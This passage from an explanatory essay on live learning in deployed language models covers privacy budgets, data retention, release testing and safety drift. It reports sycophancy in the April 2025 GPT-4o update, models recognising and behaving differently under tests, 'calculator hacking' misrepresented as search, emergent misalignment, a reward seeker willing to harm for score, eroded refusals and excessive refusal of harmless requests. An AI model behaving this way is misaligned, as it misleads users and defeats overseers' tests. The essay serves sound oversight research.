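Even protection per user can wear away if a model keeps learning. Each update gives an observer another result to examine, so the losses add up for anyone whose data went into several of them. If she contributes to k updates with losses ε₁ to εₖ, her total loss is at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ,

and the δ terms add up too. Suppose a service updates its model every five hours, as Cursor does with Composer. That makes 144 updates in 30 days. If each has an ε of 0.1 per user, someone who contributes to all of them reaches 14.4. A sharper theorem, called advanced composition, reduces this to about 7.3 in exchange for adding 0.00001 to δ, but the observer from the earlier example could still become more than 99.9% sure.

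Privacy losses don't add up across different people. If 144 groups of users each contribute to a different update, each person's loss stays at 0.1. Later updates start from a model that a person's data helped to train, but they don't use that data again, and nothing done to a model afterwards can weaken a guarantee about its earlier training. This also limits the sort of reawakening that Li and colleagues found.

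A developer could therefore give each user a lifetime privacy budget. If losses simply add up, a budget of 2 with a loss of 0.1 per update allows 20 updates, which a constant user would use up in just over four days. The model would then learn mostly from newcomers and occasional users. Updating less often with larger batches would partly avoid this, but would sacrifice the fresh data that makes rapid live learning attractive.

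### Learning on phones

Phone keyboards are the best-known example of private learning from live use. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many phones. Each phone briefly trains its copy on what its owner has typed and returns only the change in the weights. The server averages these changes into a new model. Google began testing the method in its Gboard keyboard in 2017, using phones that were idle, charging and on Wi-Fi.

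Keeping typed text on the phone keeps the raw text private, but the weight changes computed from it can still reveal some of that text. Cryptography can let the server see only the sum of many phones' changes, and differential privacy can limit what the final model reveals. Federated learning also suits per-user protection, because each phone sends one combined change that the system can clip to a maximum size. Google later added per-user differential privacy to Gboard models and limited how often the same phone could take part, which limits the accumulated privacy loss.

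For most chatbots, federated learning would hide little from the developer, because users' messages already go to its servers to be answered. The largest models also don't fit on a phone, although a phone could train a small adapter for a smaller model.

### VaultGemma and the cost of the guarantee

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion weights that used differential privacy throughout its initial training. The guarantee, ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to each document or person. The same document could appear in the training data up to seven times, which would raise the basic limit on ε to 14 for a document that fits in one sequence. The team tested the model on about a million samples of training text and detected no memorisation, but they found some in every earlier Gemma model they compared.

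VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 1B. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, it scored 51.8% compared with 71.3%. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Sinha and colleagues rated VaultGemma about equal to ordinary models from five years earlier.

We might expect a differentially private model to know fewer obscure facts, since that is close to the purpose of the method. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that it also makes more false claims. When they asked models to write encyclopaedia articles on scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 XL, which was released in 2019, before those articles existed, did about as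 well as VaultGemma.

They also taught invented facts to the much smaller GPT-2. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times during training. The dataset was tiny, and private training works best with very large batches, so the threshold would differ in a big system. The direction of the result still makes sense. It suggests using private training for habits that thousands of users share, such as when a coding assistant should stay silent, and keeping facts about one team, such as its use of pnpm, in that team's memory store, where people can restrict and delete them.

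### Logs that explain an update

Deleting user data can conflict with oversight. If a chatbot picks up a harmful habit from live use, investigators will want to see the conversations, reactions and rewards behind the update. Users may have asked the developer to delete some of these records. Without them, it may be impossible to explain why the model changed.

A similar conflict arose in 2025, when The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May a US magistrate judge, Ona T. Wang, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. She wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The order applied even to temporary chats (Willison, 2025),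 and it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business use of the API, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI objected that the order overrode its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days.

Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that the duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an order the judge filed on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep some chats from April to September, but not those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It said only a small legal and security team could open them.

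The judge's concern was reasonable, because nobody can know what deleted chats would have proved. But the order required OpenAI to keep the private conversations of a huge number of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. It also showed that a company can promise deletion only as far as the law allows. Customers with a zero-data-retention agreement were unaffected, since OpenAI had never stored their chats.

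Developers can preserve much of what an investigation needs without keeping users' conversations. For each update, they can record the reward formula, the number of users and conversations, the spread of rewards and the test results. Christakis describes one provider that keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the numerical scores from its safety filters for up to seven. Scores linked to an account are still personal data, but they reveal far less than the conversations.

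The developer could keep the text itself under restricted access for a short, fixed period, long enough to test the new checkpoint and monitor it in use. Users could opt in to a longer period. If a serious fault appears, the developer could preserve only the batches that may have caused it and tell the people affected. Some faults will emerge after the text has been deleted, and investigators will then have to reproduce them with test conversations. This makes investigation harder, but keeping every chat indefinitely in case it becomes useful would be worse. Saved checkpoints also need a time limit, unless they were trained with a strong per-user privacy guarantee, because a copy kept for rollback retains whatever the model memorised.

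## Evaluation: testing one update before release

An update can make a system worse even if every user agreed to share the data used to make it. Before releasing an update, a developer needs evidence that it achieves its purpose, causes no serious regression and introduces no new harmful behaviour.

Suppose a developer updates a chatbot to explain medical topics more clearly. The developer can check for the improvement by giving the old and new checkpoints the same questions and asking readers to compare the answers without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. It can check for regressions by rerunning tests that the old checkpoint passed, such as those on drug doses, arithmetic and refusals. New harmful behaviour is harder to find because the developer doesn't know in advance what to test for. For instance, the new checkpoint might start agreeing with people who want to stop taking their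 medication, and there may be no test for this if no earlier version did it.

### Kinds of test

| Test | How it works | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | The model answers a fixed set of prompts, and people or programs grade the answers | Regressions on known tasks | Anything the prompts don't cover |
| Expert trial | Experienced staff talk freely with the model | Odd habits or changes of tone that no score measures | Rare faults |
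| Blocking safety test | The developer probes for serious harms and stops the launch if the result is bad | Harms the developer already takes seriously | Faults it has not made grounds for stopping a launch |
| A/B test | Some users get the new version and others keep the old one | What users prefer and how they behave | Harm that users enjoy or can't see |
| Staged release | The developer gives the new version to a growing share of users | Faults in real use, before they reach everyone | Faults that take longer to appear than the stages last |

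The results of these tests are not interchangeable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card*, one of the safety reports the company publishes with its models, says that its offline tests use conversations close to a worst case, typically very long ones that already contain bad behaviour from earlier models. A 10% failure rate on these tests therefore doesn't mean that one in ten ordinary conversations goes wrong. A low score can also be a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, one poor result on hateful content came from requests to translate offensive text, and the company's rules allow such translations.

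Expert trials are the hardest evaluations to fit into rapid live learning. Cursor runs automated tests on each Composer checkpoint, but its five-hour cycle leaves little time for anyone to learn how the model behaves.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these tests in place when it released a GPT-4o update that it soon had to withdraw. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the fault got through.

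OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them in one model. This update included changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Several changes can each make a model more agreeable by an amount too small to notice, but have an obvious effect when combined.

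The combined model did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users in the test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

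OpenAI says some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and flatter users, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test, although its principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI decided to launch the model because users had responded well to it.

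The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found more dangerous behaviour, including encouraging anger and impulsive actions. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The release was staged over a single day, which was too short for OpenAI to recognise the fault before all users had the new model.

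OpenAI called the restored version more balanced, but chief executive Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these updates included the restored version, which dated from late March. The company didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Testing only whether HH was more sycophantic than its predecessor would therefore have set too low a standard.

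Willison (2025), in a commentary also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers. He is right about the April decision, but letting any tester's unease block a launch would go too far, because almost any change of tone will bother someone. A better rule would be to delay the launch until the testers have turned their concern into example conversations and checked how often the problem occurs.

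### When approval is both the reward and the test

The A/B result was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. A simple model shows why. Let A be users' approval of an answer, Q how much the answer really helps them, and F how much it flatters them. If b is the extra approval that each unit of flattery earns, then

A = Q + bF,

and an update changes approval by

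ΔA = ΔQ + bΔF.

Suppose b is 1, and an update lowers real help by 2 points and raises flattery by 5. Approval then rises by 3. Training that rewards approval pushes the model towards this kind of change, and the update looks like an improvement in an A/B test that measures approval. Adding more users to the test makes the estimate of approval more precise, but it still doesn't measure real help.

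An A/B test can still catch faults that users dislike, but not a fault that makes them approve when they shouldn't, such as flattery. Counting how often users return has the same weakness, because flattery may bring them back too.

Users' reactions did reveal the GPT-4o fault within days, but the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who posted examples that other people could judge. An A/B test is less likely to reveal such a fault. People mostly rate answers about their own ideas, where flattery is harder to recognise than in answers about someone else's, and the developer averages the results.

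Developers therefore need at least one test that doesn't depend on the approval they trained for. They could ask doctors to check medical answers, or ask real users a week later whether the advice had worked. They could also have two simulated users ask the same factual question while expressing opposite opinions, then see whether the answer changes to suit each user. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should be a better reward than an immediate thumbs-up, but once developers train on it, they need a different test.

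### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to:

- treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and a troubling personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the numbers look good
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its other tests and give more weight to hands-on trials
- in some cases, let volunteers try an early "alpha" version
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

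The clearest progress is on sycophancy tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the training and test scores came from similar graders, GPT-5 may have learned partly to score well with the grader. Early measurements on real traffic offer some reassurance, with sycophancy falling by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

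It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now blocks launches over behaviour. A published score shows that the company ran a test, but not that a bad result would have stopped the release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 despite statistically significant regressions on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. It disclosed both, judged the sexual content low in severity and promised further work. OpenAI was more open about these regressions than it was about the April update, but it is still unclear what result would block a launch.

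OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which compares the old and new versions on its safety tests, came out on 27 October, more than three weeks after the update.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep giving weight to user approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The people who can block a launch over behaviour should therefore not be responsible for meeting usage targets.

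### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

OpenAI intended to change GPT-4o's personality, but an update can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to its purpose, because the same weights support many skills.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model less safe. They fine-tuned two models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests from 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5. After one pass through one of these collections, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2-7b-Chat's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Requests about malware and fraud were among the more affected. Mixing 500 examples of safe behaviour into GPT-3.5 Turbo's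 training data reduced its rate to 19.7%, still more than three times the original.

The problem has persisted in newer small models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems weakened their safety substantially, though less than training on harmful material did.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists earlier explanations, including a few unusual training examples that conflict with safety, overly aggressive training settings, and the shape of the error function that training minimises. It proposes instead that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. This would also explain why developers can often restore refusals afterwards.

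Whichever explanation is right, a deployer can't establish that an update is safe just by inspecting the training data. A school that trains an adapter on algebra exercises should still test whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals is more willing to help with harmful requests, whereas a model with emergent misalignment gives malicious answers even to harmless questions.

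Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. The model then expressed hostility to people and a desire for power when asked about other subjects. Models trained on secure code did not. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was about 20% on eight questions Betley's team had selected to show the behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, and it would still be alarming in a product.

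Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers could also produce misalignment.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters that a model learns from its original training text, some of which are malicious or sarcastic. If training rewards insecure code, the model can fit the examples by behaving more like a character who would write such code, and it then picks up that character's other habits. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, and found one pattern associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original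 model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

This pattern could give developers an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while tests of the model's answers still showed no misalignment. The answers became mildly misaligned when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But Wang and colleagues already knew what fault they were looking for, and it would be harder to find the relevant pattern for a fault that nobody had seen.

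Schreiber and Goldstein doubt that the effect is a general danger of fine-tuning. They reproduced it in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with 240 prompts, running each experiment from two random starting points. Only two models became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The effect usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, stopping earlier avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This is encouraging for developers who test several checkpoints during training, though less so for those working with the largest models, which were the most susceptible.

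The evidence on repair is also disputed. Wang and colleagues largely removed the misalignment with a few hundred good examples, even when these came from a different subject. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly quick recovery in a model trained on risky financial advice. However, their good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the apparent quick recovery largely disappeared. They studied only one model, so this doesn't overturn the other results, but a developer shouldn't assume that a little good data will repair a bad update.

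During live learning, a programmer may accept working code without noticing a security flaw, and the developer may then reward the model for writing it. Wang and colleagues needed a high share of bad code to cause broad misalignment, which suggests that a few such mistakes would not cause it. But those mistakes could still teach the model to write insecure code, which is reason enough to check accepted edits for flaws before training on them.

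Testers also need to look beyond an overall misalignment score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, and that a low rate could hide a large change in one behaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a large model on tasks with flawed rewards. It became willing to do serious harm for a high score, but the usual tests, which offered no such reward, showed almost no misalignment.

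### What 3,000 clean tests can rule out

Even a well-designed test can miss a fault because the fault is rare. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests, chosen at random from realistic use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

The usual 95% standard rules out any rate that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

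p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

The developer can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.1%. The true rate could be zero, or it could be just under 0.1%, which would mean almost 1,000 failures in a million conversations. In general, n tests without a failure rule out rates above about 3/n, so the developer would need about three million such tests to rule out rates above one in a million.

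This calculation is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that the tests are independent, so 100 questions reworded 30 times each don't count as 3,000 tests. It also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

Tests on random samples of users are especially likely to miss harm to small groups of vulnerable people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite an OpenAI analysis in which 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 3,000 users would include about two of them. Developers need to test for such cases deliberately, for example with conversations that clinicians help write.

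### Replaying old conversations

Developers can run many more realistic tests by reusing past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing identifying details and the old model's last answer, and having the new model write a replacement. Other models then check the new answers for known faults and search for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI piloted the method for GPT-5.4's release, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, and used it again for GPT-5.5.

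In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked the forecasts against what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. For faults whose frequency changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in 7 of 13. Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations, but it recognised traditional tests almost every time.

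Across all 20 faults tracked for GPT-5.4, replay forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. The biggest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Even at the real rate, a random test of 3,000 responses would have had about a 35% chance of finding no cases.

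OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault just below that limit could occur almost 500 times in 100 million messages. Developers still need people to try to provoke rare but severe harms.

Replay also checks only one new answer at a time, so it can't show how a user might change over weeks of flattery. It uses chats only from people who let OpenAI use them for improvement, and it leaves out temporary chats and conversations with attached files. If people who discuss their health are more likely to opt out, the test will underrepresent health conversations, where a bad answer could do the most harm. Developers could fill this gap with invented cases or paid volunteers.

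Some faults will appear only when people start using the new version, so a staged release should be slow enough to reveal them. A developer should decide in advance how long each stage will last and what result would prevent the next one from starting. A few hours may be enough to test a change to code formatting, but a trial of a warmer chatbot could need several weeks because users take time to become dependent on it.

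## Evaluation over time: many small updates

A developer that updates its system every few hours has to judge more than a thousand updates a year. Each one may pass its tests while the system slowly gets worse. Drift is the accumulated difference between how a system behaved when it was tested and how it behaves now. To limit drift, developers should compare each update with both the version they first tested and the one just before it, and repeat their full tests on a schedule.

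### The argument that tests expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that safety tests expire once a system learns from use. Its argument has three steps:

1. A test result describes the model that the testers examined.
2. A model that learns from its users does not stay the same.
3. The result therefore becomes a less and less reliable description of the model in use.

The conclusion follows only if learning also changes the behaviour the test covered. If a coding assistant learns only to use pnpm, its weights will change, but the result of an earlier test of whether it helps people make biological weapons probably still holds.

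The Initiative supports this missing premise with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. When testers first examine it, CodeBot refuses to write malware, has limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities and writes secure code. It then learns from its users for six months. It gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Some users object to its refusals by explaining that they are security professionals. They are usually telling the truth, so CodeBot learns to comply when someone objects, even if that person is lying. It may also learn to recognise testers' formal, systematic questions and behave more cautiously when answering them.

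The developer could detect the first two changes by rerunning the original tests. The third is more serious because it makes the repeated tests unreliable too. Models can already recognise tests without learning from use, and GPT-5.2 recognised traditional tests almost every time. Live learning could make the problem worse if test conversations enter the training data, so developers should keep those conversations out.

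Most live learning happens in steps, which makes the second premise weaker than it looks. Cursor, for example, tests each fixed Composer checkpoint before users get it, although the five-hour cycle limits Cursor mostly to automated tests. The Initiative accepts that a test result stays valid until the next update.

The Initiative's argument covers only changes to the weights, but a change in an agent's notes can also make earlier test results out of date. If the notes are plain text, testers can at least read them and run their tests with the notes loaded.

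Tests of frozen systems can go out of date too. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning in deployed systems, argues that a fixed system either degrades as the world changes or needs people to step in, and that both are risky. A frozen coding assistant might keep recommending a library after researchers have found a security flaw in it. This is a good reason to update systems, but not to update them without thorough tests.

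### The risk over a year

One update every five hours makes about 1,750 a year. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of carrying a serious fault past the developer's tests, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.83.

To reduce this to 5%, the developer would need tests that let a serious fault through in only about one update in 34,000. It would also struggle to show that the chance per update was as low as 0.1%. By the 3/n rule for clean tests, that would take about 3,000 consecutive updates without a serious fault, or 20 months of updating.

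The independence assumption is doubtful because each update starts from the previous checkpoint and usually uses the same reward formula, training method and tests. The expected number of faulty updates is 1.75 a year either way, but dependence changes how they cluster. If one flaw in the reward typically spoiled ten updates in a row before anyone noticed, there would be 0.175 such runs a year on average, and the chance of at least one in a year would be about 16%. A year with a run would typically have about ten faulty updates.

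Dependence can also make updates push the weights in the same direction. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that updates don't move the weights at random, because random movement would rarely damage safety, whereas the damage in published evidence is common, rapid and dependent on the task. Users who keep bringing the same kind of work could therefore repeatedly weaken the same safeguard, even if no single update has a serious fault.

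### Bio-creep

Medical researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. A company can sometimes win approval for a drug by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the latest one, a series of drugs can all pass, each slightly worse than the one before.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same risk in diagnostic software. They simulated a company that keeps proposing new versions of a program, and measured each version's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). A new version was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improved.

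In one simulation, each proposal lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures switched roles each time. Every step met the standard, but every two steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table shows the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

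| Approval rule | Steady decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing a new version with the last one failed in the first simulation because each approval lowered the standard for the next. Comparing it with the original failed in the second because the original was poor, so a new version could lose much of the improvement made since then and still pass. Comparing it with every approved version worked in both simulations.

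That last rule also limits how many mistaken approvals the company can expect over a period. This matters when updates are frequent, because a test that wrongly passes 5% of unacceptable updates would let through about 88 of 1,750. But strict rules delay good changes. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 75.3% under the strictest rule, 77.1% when the company compared only with the last version, and 79.0% when it approved everything.

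For a chatbot, a developer could approximate the strict rule by comparing each update's test scores with those of the original and the previous version, and with the best score so far on each test. The best of many noisy scores is partly luck, so the comparison needs a small margin. The original also needs to be sound, since even the GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was too flattering.

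No automatic rule is reliable if the users change. Feng and colleagues ran a simulation in which the relative merits of the versions kept shifting. Under the strict rule, sensitivity averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for the unchanged original. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. A chatbot's users and their requests change constantly. Feng and colleagues suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. That is far too seldom for a system like Composer, which would go through about 144 updates between reviews even if they were monthly.

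### Safety after a series of harmless updates

Language models can lose much more than 5 points in a single step. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary material from medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. The model's safety score, which combined refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, started at 91.4 and fell after each subject, to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9.

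The order of updates can matter as much as their content. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to complete code, summarise German texts and answer science questions, trying all six orders. They then gave each model 240 harmful requests. The share it complied with rose every time, from 52.1% to an average of 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Llama's rate rose to only 10.4% after training on science questions first, but it averaged 47.7% when that training came last. A developer therefore can't test an update on one checkpoint and assume it will be equally safe on another.

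One of the Mistral sequences shows why it matters to compare updates with the original model. The model complied with 52.1% of harmful requests at the start, 72.9% after two tasks and 57.9% after the third. The third update looks like a 15-point improvement in safety when compared with the version before it, but the model still complied with more harmful requests than the original did.

These were fairly old models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the runs included no safety training, which a careful developer would add. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 examples of good refusals and helpful answers into each stage, Mistral's compliance with harmful requests fell to 1.0%. But it also refused 66.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, up from 13.0% originally. Its scores on the three tasks were about the same with and without the safety examples, so a developer who tracked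 only those scores would have missed both the harmful compliance and the excessive refusals. The tests for each update should therefore include harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

### Limits on drift

The Initiative's first proposed remedy is a drift limit. The developer measures how far the model has moved from the tested checkpoint and runs the full tests again if it has moved too far. One possible measure is the KL divergence. Let π₀ be the tested checkpoint, πₖ the model after k updates, and R a fixed set of prompts that the developer never uses for training. The drift is

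Dₖ = (1/|R|) Σₓ Σᵧ πₖ(y|x) log [πₖ(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where x runs over the prompts in R and y over the possible outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. This formula puts the two models in the opposite order from the one for forgetting, so it counts most heavily the things that the new model often does and the tested model rarely did.

The main weakness is that an average can hide a rare but dangerous change. Suppose the tested checkpoint gave a harmful answer to a certain prompt 0.7% of the time, and the updated model gives it every time. The drift on that prompt is log(1/0.007), or about 5 nats. If this happens on one prompt in 10,000 and nothing else changes, the average drift is

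5 / 10,000 = 0.0005.

A slightly friendlier tone that added 0.01 nats on every prompt would move the average 20 times as much as the harmful change. A limit strict enough to catch the harmful change would therefore require new tests after almost any harmless change.

Separate limits for sensitive subjects would help, as would a limit on the largest change for any one prompt. Both still depend on which prompts the developer chose and how it ran the model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with their step-by-step thinking switched off and on. One model with 1.7 billion weights gave unsafe answers to 31.7% of harmful requests with thinking off and 40.8% with it on. The rate differed even though the weights were identical, so a developer has to measure drift in every mode users can choose.

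The starting point for the measurement matters here too, as it does for bio-creep. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on controlling robots, gives an example. Suppose each update moves the centre of a bell-shaped distribution by the same distance v in the same direction. The KL divergence between one version and the next is v²/2, but the divergence from the original after K updates is K²v²/2. If v is 0.1, consecutive versions differ by only 0.005 nats, but after 144 updates the divergence from the original is about 104 nats. If the updates went in random directions instead, it would average 0.72 nats. A limit on each update therefore gives little protection when all the updates go in the same direction.

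It is also unclear how well drift tracks harm. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three small models on a series of tasks and measured how far their next-token predictions drifted from those of the original models. Greater drift went with lower accuracy when the tasks came in one order (a correlation of −0.85), but only weakly in the reverse order (−0.29). They conclude that the measure needs more validation before anyone uses it to set thresholds. Their results are also limited evidence about safety, because they compared drift with accuracy.

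A model that stays close to the original also keeps the original's faults. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also trained Mistral to match the original model's output probabilities on the 500 safety examples. This prevented most of the decline, but the model still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests because the original had complied with about half.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that if an outcome is impossible for the original model, it stays impossible for any model within a finite KL divergence of it. This is an advantage of KL limits, but it rules out very little in practice because language models give almost every text at least a tiny probability. Exceeding a drift limit is a good reason to run more tests, but staying within one is weak evidence that a model is safe.

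### Logs, separate parts and continuous certification

The Initiative also suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learns from use. Logs make a fault easier to trace, though they can't prevent it. If a fault is present in the latest checkpoint and absent from the first, the developer can test the checkpoint halfway between them, then keep halving the remaining range. This finds the responsible update among 1,750 in about 11 tests. The method is reliable only if the fault persists once it appears, which may not be true of behaviour that rises and falls as Mistral's did. It also requires the developer to keep old checkpoints, which creates privacy risks.

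Another proposal is to separate the stable parts of a system, which hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. Guo and colleagues tried a version of this that finds the directions in an adapter's weights that matter most for safe answers, then removes most of each update's movement in those directions. After each stage, it compares the model's refusals with the original's and adds safety training if they have fallen by more than 5%. After five stages, the safety score was 81.6 with this method and 24.9 without it. The protected model still lost almost 10 points in total, but it lost only about 2 per stage, so a check that allowed a 5-point drop from the previous version would have passed every update.

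*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to teach a model new preferences. It shrinks the part of each update that overlaps with earlier updates. This protects what the model learned before, which could include faults.

Freezing the original weights and training only an adapter is not enough to keep a model safe. Guo's and Ruellan's teams both did this, and their unprotected models still became much less safe, because a model's behaviour depends on the adapter as well as the original weights. A separate filter that checks the model's answers and never learns from users would be more stable, though it could catch only the harms it was built to recognise.

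Continuous certification would replace a single approval with constant monitoring, letting regulators see the model's behaviour in real time. But good evaluations are slow, and an outside audit that took three weeks would describe a checkpoint about 100 updates old. The Initiative suggests including a validity period in test reports, which is easier to put into practice. A report could expire after a month or when the model exceeds its drift limit, whichever comes first. The developer could then keep the service running but would have to stop updating the model until someone retested it.

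### Checks inside the model

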